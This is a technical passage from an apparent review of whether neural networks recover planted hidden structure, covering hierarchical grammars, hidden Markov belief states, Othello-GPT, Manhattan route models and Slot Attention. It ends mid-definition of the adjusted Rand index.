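They counted a task as learned once the error on new strings fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The law held as they varied the vocabulary and the numbers of synonyms, levels and classes. Their main networks were convolutional, with filters that each covered exactly one expansion, so the architecture already matched the structure of the tree. Fully connected networks, without this help, also learned the task but seemed to need about $2^L$ times as many examples. In this case that would be about 33,000, still only 0.2% of the strings.

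### Finding synonyms by counting

The first two visible symbols form one of 64 pairs, eight for each hidden symbol that could lie above them. The label affects the pair only through that hidden symbol, so synonyms have identical correlations with the label:

$$P(\text{class} \mid \text{pair}) = P(\text{class} \mid \text{hidden symbol}).$$

A learner can count how often each pair occurs with each class, group the pairs whose counts match, and replace every pair with the name of its group. This halves the string's length, and the learner can repeat the process until it reaches the label.

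The counts have to be accurate enough to tell the groups apart. Because the rules are random, each hidden symbol is more common in some classes than in others. The probability of a class given a particular pair typically differs from its average by a fraction $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. In the example that is 35%, or about 4 percentage points either side of 12.5%. With $P$ training examples, each combination of a pair and a class appears $P/(n_c m v)$ times on average, so chance alone typically changes the count by a fraction $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. The two fractions are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is 4,096 in the example. Each combination then appears about eight times, and the rules and chance each typically change that count by about three.

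Cagnetta and colleagues prove that a two-layer network that sees only one pair can group the synonyms in a single training step at this sample size. They haven't proved this for full deep networks, where the evidence is a close match with experiment. A program that alternates single training steps with explicit clustering needs only about $\sqrt{n_c}\,m^L$ data points, or 1,450 in the example, so ordinary training doesn't make the best use of the data.

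This family of problems predates the model. Cagnetta and colleagues credit Mossel with introducing it in 2016 to highlight how much learning depends on correlations between inputs and labels. They credit Malach and Shalev-Shwartz with a 2018 iterative clustering algorithm that can solve these problems.

To check whether trained networks really group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every expansion at one level with a random synonym, which leaves the label unchanged, and measured how far a layer's activations moved. The *synonymic sensitivity* of layer $k$ to swaps at level $l$ is

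$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y)\rVert^2\rangle},$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the layer's activations on string $x$, $P_l x$ is the same string after the swaps, and $y$ is an unrelated string. A layer that ignores the swaps scores 0, and one that treats the swapped string like an unrelated one scores 1.

They ran the same case as above. Swaps at the lowest level stopped mattering from the second layer onwards, swaps one level up from the third layer, and so on. This happened for all levels at the same training-set size, which was also where the test error fell. The lowest level determines how much data is needed because it is farthest from the label and has the weakest correlations. If the network received the four hidden symbols directly above the string instead of the eight visible ones, it would need only $8 \times 8^2 = 512$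 examples by the same law. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) describes the general principle that the longest path connecting a group of symbols to the target determines how much data the learner needs.

Insensitivity to synonym swaps is in one respect better evidence than a successful probe, because a network that only passed on the visible string would react strongly to the swaps. But it doesn't show that the network has learned the exact rules. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) states that no learner can in general recover those rules from labelled strings alone, but that each layer of a deep convolutional network can learn a substitute good enough for the task. Part of the difference between the substitute and the exact rules is harmless relabelling, because exchanging the names of two hidden symbols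 throughout the grammar leaves the data unchanged.

Shallow networks did much worse. On two-level grammars, two-layer networks needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings just to reduce the error to 70% of the error from guessing. But depth alone wasn't enough. Deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where training doesn't change the internal features, still made errors on new strings after training on nearly all the others, even when their architecture matched the tree.

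### Planted symbols that aren't natural latents

The hidden symbols satisfy mediation, because an expansion is independent of the rest of the string given the symbol it came from, but they fail redundancy. In the worked example, eight symbols with eight expansions each use up all 64 pairs, so every string is equally likely and the visible symbols are independent of one another. No learner could therefore find the hierarchy from the strings without labels.

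The label is also hard to work out from part of a string. Hiding one of the eight visible symbols leaves, on average, three or four of the eight classes possible, so the label is more like the parity of the noisy cells than their majority.

Success in this world therefore shows that a network can find the intermediate variables one task requires, but not that learners with other tasks would find the same ones. Grammars with fewer expansions come closer to testing whether they would. If $mv$ is smaller than $v^s$, some expansions never occur, so the visible symbols are correlated and there is structure to find without labels.

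### Transformers on longer strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on unlabelled strings from grammars whose trees vary in shape. The trees have seven levels, counting the root and the visible string, and each hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols. In the hardest of their main grammars, every level below the root has only three distinct symbols, and each hidden symbol has three or four possible expansions. Short stretches of a string are ambiguous. A typical string has about 250 symbols and carries about 268 bits of information, roughly two-thirds of what 250 independent symbols would carry, so it contains regularities that a learner can find.

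The transformers were the size of the smallest GPT-2 and learned to predict the next symbol from 4.9 billion symbols of text. Allen-Zhu and Li then fitted a linear probe to name the hidden symbols above each position. The probe could combine last-layer activations from the whole string, weighted by position. These are its accuracies (in per cent) on the hardest grammar:

| Levels above the visible string | Next-symbol transformer | Same task, fixed attention | Masked-symbol transformer | Untrained transformer |
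|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

Training adds 50 percentage points over the untrained control at three levels up, but only 25 points at five levels up, because the probe already does fairly well on the untrained control there. A symbol's position alone probably reveals a good deal about which large phrase it belongs to.

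To identify a phrase at its last symbol, the probe needed only the activations at that position or right next to it. The next-symbol transformers therefore store a phrase's identity where the phrase ends, the earliest point at which they could determine it. The masked-symbol transformer, which learned to fill in missing symbols using context from both sides, didn't store the higher levels there. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that it can usually predict a missing symbol by matching patterns in the nearest 20 or so symbols, without working out the larger structure.

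The standard way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which builds long phrases out of shorter ones. Suppose a phrase running from position $k$ to position $j$ consists of two shorter phrases that meet at $i$. If the network stores each phrase where it ends, position $j$ has to look up the phrase stored at $i$. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the remaining attention favoured such pairs of neighbouring phrase ends. They take this as strong evidence that the transformers largely imitate dynamic programming.

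The table shows that a network can encode the hidden symbols without attention that follows the tree. In the second column, each attention head took a plain average over a fixed number of preceding symbols, whatever those symbols were, so it couldn't follow the tree. The probe still recovered the hidden symbols as well as it did from the network with flexible attention. The network with fixed attention predicted the next symbol a little less accurately, so attention that follows the tree may improve the predictions.

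Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how networks handle text with mistakes. They replaced a random 15% of the symbols in the opening of a string and asked the network for a continuation that would be grammatical after the original opening. Networks trained on clean text succeeded about 30% of the time. Networks whose training data included some corrupted strings succeeded 60% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of corruption. The damaged openings therefore still contained much of the information about the hidden structure, but training on clean text had never required the networks to extract it from damaged strings. The hidden symbols in this grammar have some of the redundancy that natural latents require, and a learner can recover them from clean data without using that redundancy.

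In another version, each visible symbol stood for a category of words, much as "noun" does. The transformer's internal representations of 300 words grouped them by category, although the training data contained no category labels. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, but similar results across several grammars and architectures make it unlikely that the findings depended on a particular random seed.

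### Removing levels from the tree

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, varied how much of the hierarchy was in the data to test whether transformers use the hidden symbols as well as store them. Their trees are binary and four levels deep, giving strings of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of four, and the rules have unequal probabilities. To filter the data at depth $k$, they drew the $2^k$ symbols at that depth independently given the root, with each symbol's probabilities unchanged, and generated everything below as usual. With $k=0$ the whole hierarchy is present, and with $k=4$ the visible symbols are independent given the root.

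For each version, belief propagation, given the grammar's rules, computes the exact answer by passing probabilities up and down the tree. Transformers trained only on examples came close to its accuracy, both at naming the root and at filling in a masked symbol. They also matched its probabilities, although the training data contained only the correct symbols.

In the most convincing test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues deliberately trained a transformer on filtered strings and tested it on strings with the full hierarchy. Its accuracy at naming the root matched that of belief propagation that wrongly assumed the test strings had the same tree structure as the training strings. The two also matched when they trained the transformer on the full hierarchy and tested it on filtered strings. A network that relied on an unrelated method would be unlikely to lose accuracy by the same amounts.

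They then probed the masked-symbol network, which had four layers to match the four levels. Probes on each layer accurately predicted hidden symbols up to the corresponding height in the tree, but were less accurate for symbols above it. The probes were small neural networks, each trained on 16,384 labelled examples, and were flexible enough to compute part of the answer themselves. But every layer had the same kind of probe and the same examples, so the differences between layers must come from the transformer.

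This network also learned to name the root from far fewer labelled strings than a network without the masked-symbol training, even when its existing weights stayed fixed. That meets the demanding standard of helping with a new task, but the task came from the same tree, so the hidden symbols were bound to help with it.

Two proofs show that transformers can do this kind of calculation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer that carries out belief propagation with one layer per level. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that deep transformers can predict the next word in grammars of fixed depth. Neither proof implies that training will find such a solution, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues don't claim that their trained network exactly implements their construction.

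### The order in which levels appear

In the masked-symbol task, the transformer learned the hierarchy from the bottom up. Its predictions first matched a version of belief propagation that used only short-range correlations, then versions that used progressively longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same order. After their original GPT-2 design had trained for 2,500 steps on what appears to be their hardest grammar, a probe on it had 99.5% accuracy one level above the string. Four and five levels up, the probe's accuracy was 59.9% and 68.7%, no better than on an untrained network. After 50,000 steps, those figures had risen to 84.4% and 80.5%.

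Networks can also learn from the top down. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses networks that learn the properties of items in a tree of categories, and these networks learn the broad distinctions first. Suppose, for example, that a network has to output the kingdom and the name of each of two animals and two plants. If the network has two layers, no nonlinearities and small starting weights, the time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's singular value. The pattern that separates animals from plants has a singular value of $\sqrt{3}$, and those that separate the two animals or the two plants have a singular value of 1, so the network learns to tell the kingdoms apart about 1.7 times as fast as it learns to tell apart the members of each kingdom.

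Both orders arise because learners pick up the strongest correlations first. For a learner filling in a missing symbol, these are with neighbours that share a recent ancestor, while for one listing properties, they come from properties that many items share. If training stops early, different learners will therefore have learned different abstractions, even if all of them would eventually recover the whole tree.

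### Unequal rules and variable trees

The original Random Hierarchy Model makes all $m$ expansions of a symbol equally likely, but words and phrases in real languages have very unequal frequencies. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives the rules frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so a few are common and most are rare. With one level and 128 symbols that have 32 expansions each, a learner needs about $vm = 4{,}096$ examples to learn the rules if they are equally common. Under Zipf's law, it needs only about $v = 128$ to learn the most frequent rules, but many more to learn the rare ones. A network could therefore miss the rare forms of a hidden symbol while recognising its common ones, and this would barely lower its average score on typical data.

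*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets the shape of the tree vary. Each hidden symbol has $m_2$ expansions of two symbols and $m_3$ of three, so the boundaries between expansions are no longer at fixed positions. The visible string *abc* might be a single expansion, or *ab* might be one expansion and *c* the start of another.

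Counting can still work, with some corrections. Parley and colleagues' algorithm first measures the correlation between each pair of neighbouring symbols and the label, averaged over all positions. If the vocabulary is large, genuine expansions have the strongest correlations, and the algorithm groups them into synonyms as before. It then does the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations due to the pairs inside them. Finally, it marks every stretch of the string that could come from each hidden symbol and repeats the process one level up. Some of the marked stretches are false candidates, but they contribute very little to the correlations when the vocabulary is large.

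If each expansion has two symbols with probability $p_2$, the number of examples this takes is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}.$$

With $p_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, 16 symbols per level, $m_2 = 1$ and $m_3 = 16$, the formula gives 2,048 for two levels and 16,384 for three. Convolutional networks and transformers followed the predicted scaling. With three levels, though, a network with the possible expansion lengths built in needed far fewer examples than the transformer.

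This is indirect evidence of recovery. Parley and colleagues argue that a network couldn't learn from so few examples without rebuilding the tree, so they infer that it does. They derived the formula for their own algorithm and conjecture that it extends to trained networks. In their grammars, every visible symbol is at the same depth, which excludes rules that can apply to their own output, such as one that puts a clause inside a clause.

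### When the hierarchy stays hidden

The simplest reason for failure is too little data. With 1,000 examples in the worked case, each combination of a pair and a class appears about twice. That count varies by about 1.4 by chance, while the rules change it by only 0.7, so the network can't identify which pairs are synonyms. A negative result at this sample size wouldn't be evidence that the world lacks a hierarchy or that the architecture can't represent one.

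More data doesn't help if the visible groups have no correlation with the target. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of their model in which every expansion is equally common in every class. The hidden symbols still determine the label, but no single pair is correlated with it. Deep convolutional networks that matched the tree did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90% of all the strings, particularly with vocabularies of more than two symbols. With two symbols, two expansions and two classes, the task is to compute a parity. A short summary can therefore be unlearnable in practice even when it fits the architecture exactly.

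A network can also do its task without the hierarchy, as the masked-symbol transformer did when it relied on nearby symbols. Sometimes the training data fit two complete sets of rules equally well. In English, a verb agrees with its subject, which is a rule about the sentence's tree structure. In many sentences, such as "the walrus sings," the subject is also the nearest noun before the verb, so a learner could get these right with a linear rule that the verb agrees with the nearest preceding noun. "The walrus near the seals sings" distinguishes the two rules because the subject is singular and the nearest noun before the verb is plural.

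*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) asks why transformer language models nevertheless tend to choose the hierarchical rule. It compares hand-built grammars that follow the tree with ones that follow word order. In one such pair, each grammar generates 180 types of sentence, and 120 of these are common to both. The comparison uses Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{grammar} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{grammar})\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{grammar}),$$

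where the first factor on the right favours simple grammars and the second favours those that waste little probability on sentences that never occur. An ideal learner could thus prefer one grammar even if the training data contained only the 120 shared types. If it preferred the linear grammar, it would fit every training sentence, and an experimenter who had planted a tree would still have to score it as a failure.

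## Hidden states in synthetic sequences

The hidden structure of a simulated world can be a state that changes over time, rather than a tree as in a grammar. A *hidden Markov model* has a small set of hidden states. At each step it emits a visible token and moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

The tokens rarely determine which hidden state the process is in, so even a perfect learner trained on them usually can't identify it. It can instead work out the *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The builder therefore has to calculate the correct belief state for every sequence before scoring a learner.

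### Updating a belief

Write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

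Suppose a process has two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. It then switches states with probability 0.1. This gives

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees a 1. Multiplying by $T^{(1)}$ gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum gives (0.74, 0.26). If the next token is a 0, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ gives (0.154, 0.202), which normalizes to (0.43, 0.57). The observer has seen one token of each kind but now considers B more likely, because the 0 is more recent.

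Even an endless run of 1s never raises the belief in A above about 87%. On a perfect learner, a probe trained to predict the actual hidden state would therefore be wrong at least about 13% of the time, while one trained to predict the belief could be exactly right.

### A fractal in the activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two. It then emits the token that matches the resulting state with probability 0.85. They trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per position in each layer, to predict the next token from up to ten earlier ones.

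A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token updates the belief by a different formula, which shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller one nearer one of the corners. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and the resulting beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The builder planted the three states but not the fractal, which follows from the rules of inference.

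Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input and used linear regression to predict it from the final layer's activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, even for the 80% of inputs held out when they fitted the regression to only 20%. The fit improved as the network trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the target kept its shape, but the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal is therefore not an artefact of fitting many activations to a complicated shape.

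A test on Mess3 can't distinguish a network that stores beliefs about the hidden state from one that stores only its next-token forecast. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state, so both networks would produce the same fractal.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that shows whether they differ, and repeats. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The regression found this pattern only in the activations from all layers combined, not in any single layer. Combining layers makes the test easier because the regression has several times as many activations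 to use, though its error did fall as the transformer's predictions improved.

A distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one. A recurrent network therefore has to preserve it, because the network carries all its information forward in one internal state. A transformer can look back at the original tokens instead, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is less clear for transformers. Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without one. The linear pattern is therefore a finding about what training produces, and the 2024 experiments did not test whether the network uses it.

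### Worlds with several hidden parts

Two independent three-state processes have nine joint states, so a belief about the pair needs eight numbers. Tracking each process separately needs two numbers per process, or four in total, and loses no information. The difference grows exponentially with the number of processes.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five such processes and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens had separate parts. A joint belief about the hidden states of all five processes varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in a total of 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, compared with the 135 that the joint belief would have needed. The main network had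 only 120 activations per position, but networks with 480, enough to hold the joint belief, gave similar results.

The parts also occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers varied the outputs of each of the five parts in turn, holding the others fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations changed. The counts added up to 14, close to the 12 dimensions that all the parts used together. Recurrent networks showed a partial match, which modestly supports convergence across architectures.

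The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. If an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, its beliefs about the different parts depend on one another, so tracking the parts separately loses information. The transformers' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and expanded later if the noise was strong. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards representing the parts separately. It may also reflect the usual order of learning, since forecasting each part separately probably removes most of the error, and the grammar transformers also learned the strongest correlations first. Counting dimensions by variance can also miss low-variance directions that encode how the parts depend on one another.

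In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) study two interacting agents, small random automata that each take the other's output as input. If an observer sees both outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, those beliefs stay independent. A linear probe recovered both beliefs from a trained transformer with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the transformer's represented belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence moved its forecast about 98% of the way to the forecast that the new belief implies. Forecasts for some other processes could not be steered this way.

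Hiding one agent's outputs increased the dimension of the correct belief from 8 to about 22 in one set of processes, because the observer then had to guess what both agents had done together. In transformers trained on the reduced data, it took 27 dimensions on average to account for 95% of the variance, compared with 16 in those trained on all of it. Discarding data to simplify a world may therefore give the learner a more complicated variable to find.

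Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two visible streams can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so the planted agents may be only one of several valid descriptions. The probes tested only for the planted pair, so it remains open which description a transformer would learn.

### Language models reading an unfamiliar process

These transformers were all trained on the process whose states were being probed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, without training them further. Across 40 such processes, linear probes recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

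The probes could overfit, because each trained on 1,000 positions and one of the models has 4,096 activations per position. Shuffled beliefs gave very low scores, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting. But the researchers also tested sequences in which each token was independent or depended only on the one before. For three of the four families of processes, a probe could still recover much of the belief that the recent tokens would imply. A good part of the high $R^2$ therefore probably reflects a general record of recent tokens. The genuine sequences usually scored higher, by an amount that tracked the theoretical prediction.

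Interventions gave better evidence. When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the model's forecast moved towards the one implied by that belief. Inserting a random belief did not do this. Since a belief determines the next-token forecast, the change could come from the forecast information alone. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

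### The board inside Othello-GPT

In a board game, the moves completely determine the board, so an ideal observer is always certain of the board's state, and the right abstraction to test for is the board itself. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts that list only the squares played in games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and changing this representation changed the moves the network predicted.

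Whether a linear probe worked depended on the labels it was trained to predict. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black, white or empty. If an activation is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", its sign flips every turn on a square that stays black, so its average doesn't indicate the colour. Recovering the colour requires multiplying the activation by a value for whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do this because it only computes a weighted sum. With the relative labels, the researchers could control the network's predictions by adding and subtracting directions in its activations.

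Not everyone accepts that Othello-GPT has a coherent model of the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the network's world model to be fragmented, and warns that probes can make an unsound world model appear sound.

### An incoherent map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) judged sequence models by their outputs alone. They first showed why checking for legal moves isn't enough. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

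A better test examines longer continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a minimal finite automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. This suggests two scores. *Compression* measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. *Distinction* measures whether it identifies the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another.

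The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes through a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The routes were either shortest paths, shortest paths computed with distorted distances, or random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe names the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
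| Distorted shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores are partly due to how the test defines recognising a legal turn. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal turns in the wrong direction, and the test would count this as a failure to recognise them. The random-walk transformer is a fairer test, but it still failed to treat equivalent routes alike in half the pairs. This comparison is also strict, because the test counts a turn as allowed only if its probability exceeds 1%. A pair can therefore fail because a single turn gets 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other.

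Two other results are harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk transformer's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns at random. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path transformer's valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut them to 8%. The random-walk transformer still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, so its imperfect compression did little harm to its performance in this task.

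Othello-GPT did well on both scores when trained on synthetic games and badly when trained on championship games. Expert players avoid most legal moves, which may leave much of the game's structure out of the championship data. The amount of data could also matter, since *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones.

### The inductive-bias probe

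Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. When the world has a finite number of states, the *inductive-bias probe* works as follows:

1. Choose the known variable $\phi(x)$, such as the board reached by a sequence of moves $x$.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and draw a small set of labelled sequences. Repeat this to make 100 data sets of 100 examples.
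3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained model on each data set $D$.
4. Record each copy's predictions $\hat{m}_D$ on the same held-out sequences.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences, averaging over pairs and data sets.

The two scores, before rescaling, are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\left[\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\left[\hat{m}_D(x)=\hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right].$$

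R-IB is high if sequences that reach the same state get the same prediction. A model that always predicted 1 would also have a high R-IB, but its D-IB would be zero. With random binary labels, even an ideal model gives two different states the same answer half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The transformer trained on Othello had nearly the same R-IB as a copy fine-tuned from random weights (0.703 against 0.708) and a lower D-IB (0.624 against 0.843). In a simpler world, where a walker moves along a line of five positions, training raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.268 to 0.483, while an LSTM reached 0.782. The Othello test covers a narrow part of the game, because its sequences all came from 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. But models with better scores also tended to do better on new tasks, such as judging which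 player had more discs.

The models seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, its answer was often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board. The model had learned a summary that was less detailed than the full board and suited to its original task.

For a continuous world, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planetary positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned copies on simple linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and found that the copies generalised very differently from a model that received those quantities directly. The transformer also did poorly at predicting gravitational force, which follows

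$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

A program that searches for formulas found a different wrong law in each of five samples, such as a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

These formulas are weaker evidence against the transformer than they seem. The simulated planets didn't affect one another and were far lighter than their suns, so a planet's mass barely affected its orbit, and no learner could have inferred a force that depends on that mass from the orbits. But the researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and again found a wrong law. In another test, they rescaled the forces within each solar system, which removes the masses and leaves only directions and relative distances. The transformer had both in its input and still predicted the forces badly.

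The continuous version of the probe also depends on the choice of coordinates. A learner could store each orbit as an ellipse and a position along it, which determines the planet's position and velocity. Functions that are linear in velocity might still be hard for it to learn from a few examples.

### Whether the results conflict

Both kinds of result can hold for the same network. In the transformer trained on shortest paths, a linear probe found the current intersection 91% of the time, but compression was only 10%. A probe uses only the directions that encode the location, while the network's outputs can also depend on traces of the route taken there.

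Researchers also mean different things by a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of it as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. The Othello probes found such a representation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* says that the mapping between the world and the representation should ideally be a homomorphism, which means it preserves the world's structure. The compression test checks part of this stronger requirement. The inductive-bias probe tests whether the model relies on the state when it learns something new, which the interventions on Othello-GPT's board did not test.

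The 2025 results limit what a successful probe can establish about the natural abstraction hypothesis. A probe can find a variable that has little influence on generalisation, and such a variable is not much help in translating between a machine's concepts and people's.

The argument for belief states implies that a good predictor should keep distinctions that matter only later, but the fine-tuned Othello models tended to merge boards with the same legal next moves. This conflict may come from where the information is stored. In the three-bit process, the full belief was missing from the final layer, and fine-tuning may rely mostly on what that layer contains. An experimenter could check this by running the inductive-bias probe on a transformer trained on that process, giving different labels to beliefs that imply the same next-token forecast. If the fine-tuned copies confused those beliefs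 even though a probe could still separate them in the combined layers, the network would have recovered the right variable without using it to generalise.

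## Objects in synthetic scenes

A picture usually contains several objects, so a learner has to work out which pixels belong together before it can describe any of them. *Object-centric learning* is the study of whether networks can do this, usually without labels. The test images are often rendered scenes whose objects are planted variables. The rendering program records a *mask* for each object, the exact set of pixels where the object is visible.

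The datasets range from very plain to nearly photographic. Multi-dSprites shows up to five flat shapes. CLEVR has three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a grey backdrop, each in one of eight colours and either rubbery or metallic. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) keeps CLEVR's layout but covers the objects and background with 60 materials, such as brickwork, fabric and forest floor. MOVi-C and MOVi-E draw objects from a pool of about 1,000 scans and place them against detailed backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects per scene in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E.

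### How Slot Attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that much of the later work builds on. The method stores a scene in a fixed number of vectors called *slots*, in the hope that each will come to describe one object.

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $x_i$, each labelled with its position.
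2. Each slot $s_j$ starts as a random draw from the same learned normal distribution. If the slots started out identical, they would stay identical.
3. Every feature gets a matching score with every slot, $M_{ij} = k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$, where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a space with $D$ dimensions.
4. A softmax over the slots divides each feature among them:
$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}.$$
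5. Each slot takes the weighted average of the features it has won, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
6. Steps 3 to 5 run three times in training.
7. A decoder turns each slot into a full-size colour image and a score for every pixel. A second softmax over the slots converts these scores into masks that sum to one at each pixel, and the output is the sum of the images weighted by their masks.

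The only training signal is the squared difference between the output and the original image.

In step 4, a slot can gain a larger share of a feature only if the other slots' shares shrink. If a feature's scores with three slots are 2, 0 and 0, the first slot gets 79% of it. If the update raises the first score to 4, that slot gets 96%. The procedure is a learned version of soft k-means clustering, which assigns points to the nearest of several centres and then moves the centres. Because the slots are interchangeable, any slot can hold any object, and the experimenter can add slots for more crowded scenes. But the experimenter has to choose the number of slots, which gives the learner some information about the number of objects.

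Two earlier models, MONet and IODINE, also describe a scene with a set of vectors in a common format, but they encode and decode the image several times. IODINE decodes its current estimate, compares the result with the image and uses the difference to improve the estimate. Slot Attention encodes the image only once and refines the slots without decoding. It trained on CLEVR in about a day, versus about a week for IODINE on the same hardware.

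### The adjusted Rand index

The usual score compares two ways of dividing the same pixels into groups. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels shared by true object $i$ and predicted group $j$, $a_i$ the size of the object, $b_j$ the size of the group and $n$ the total number of pixels. The *adjusted Rand index*, or ARI, is

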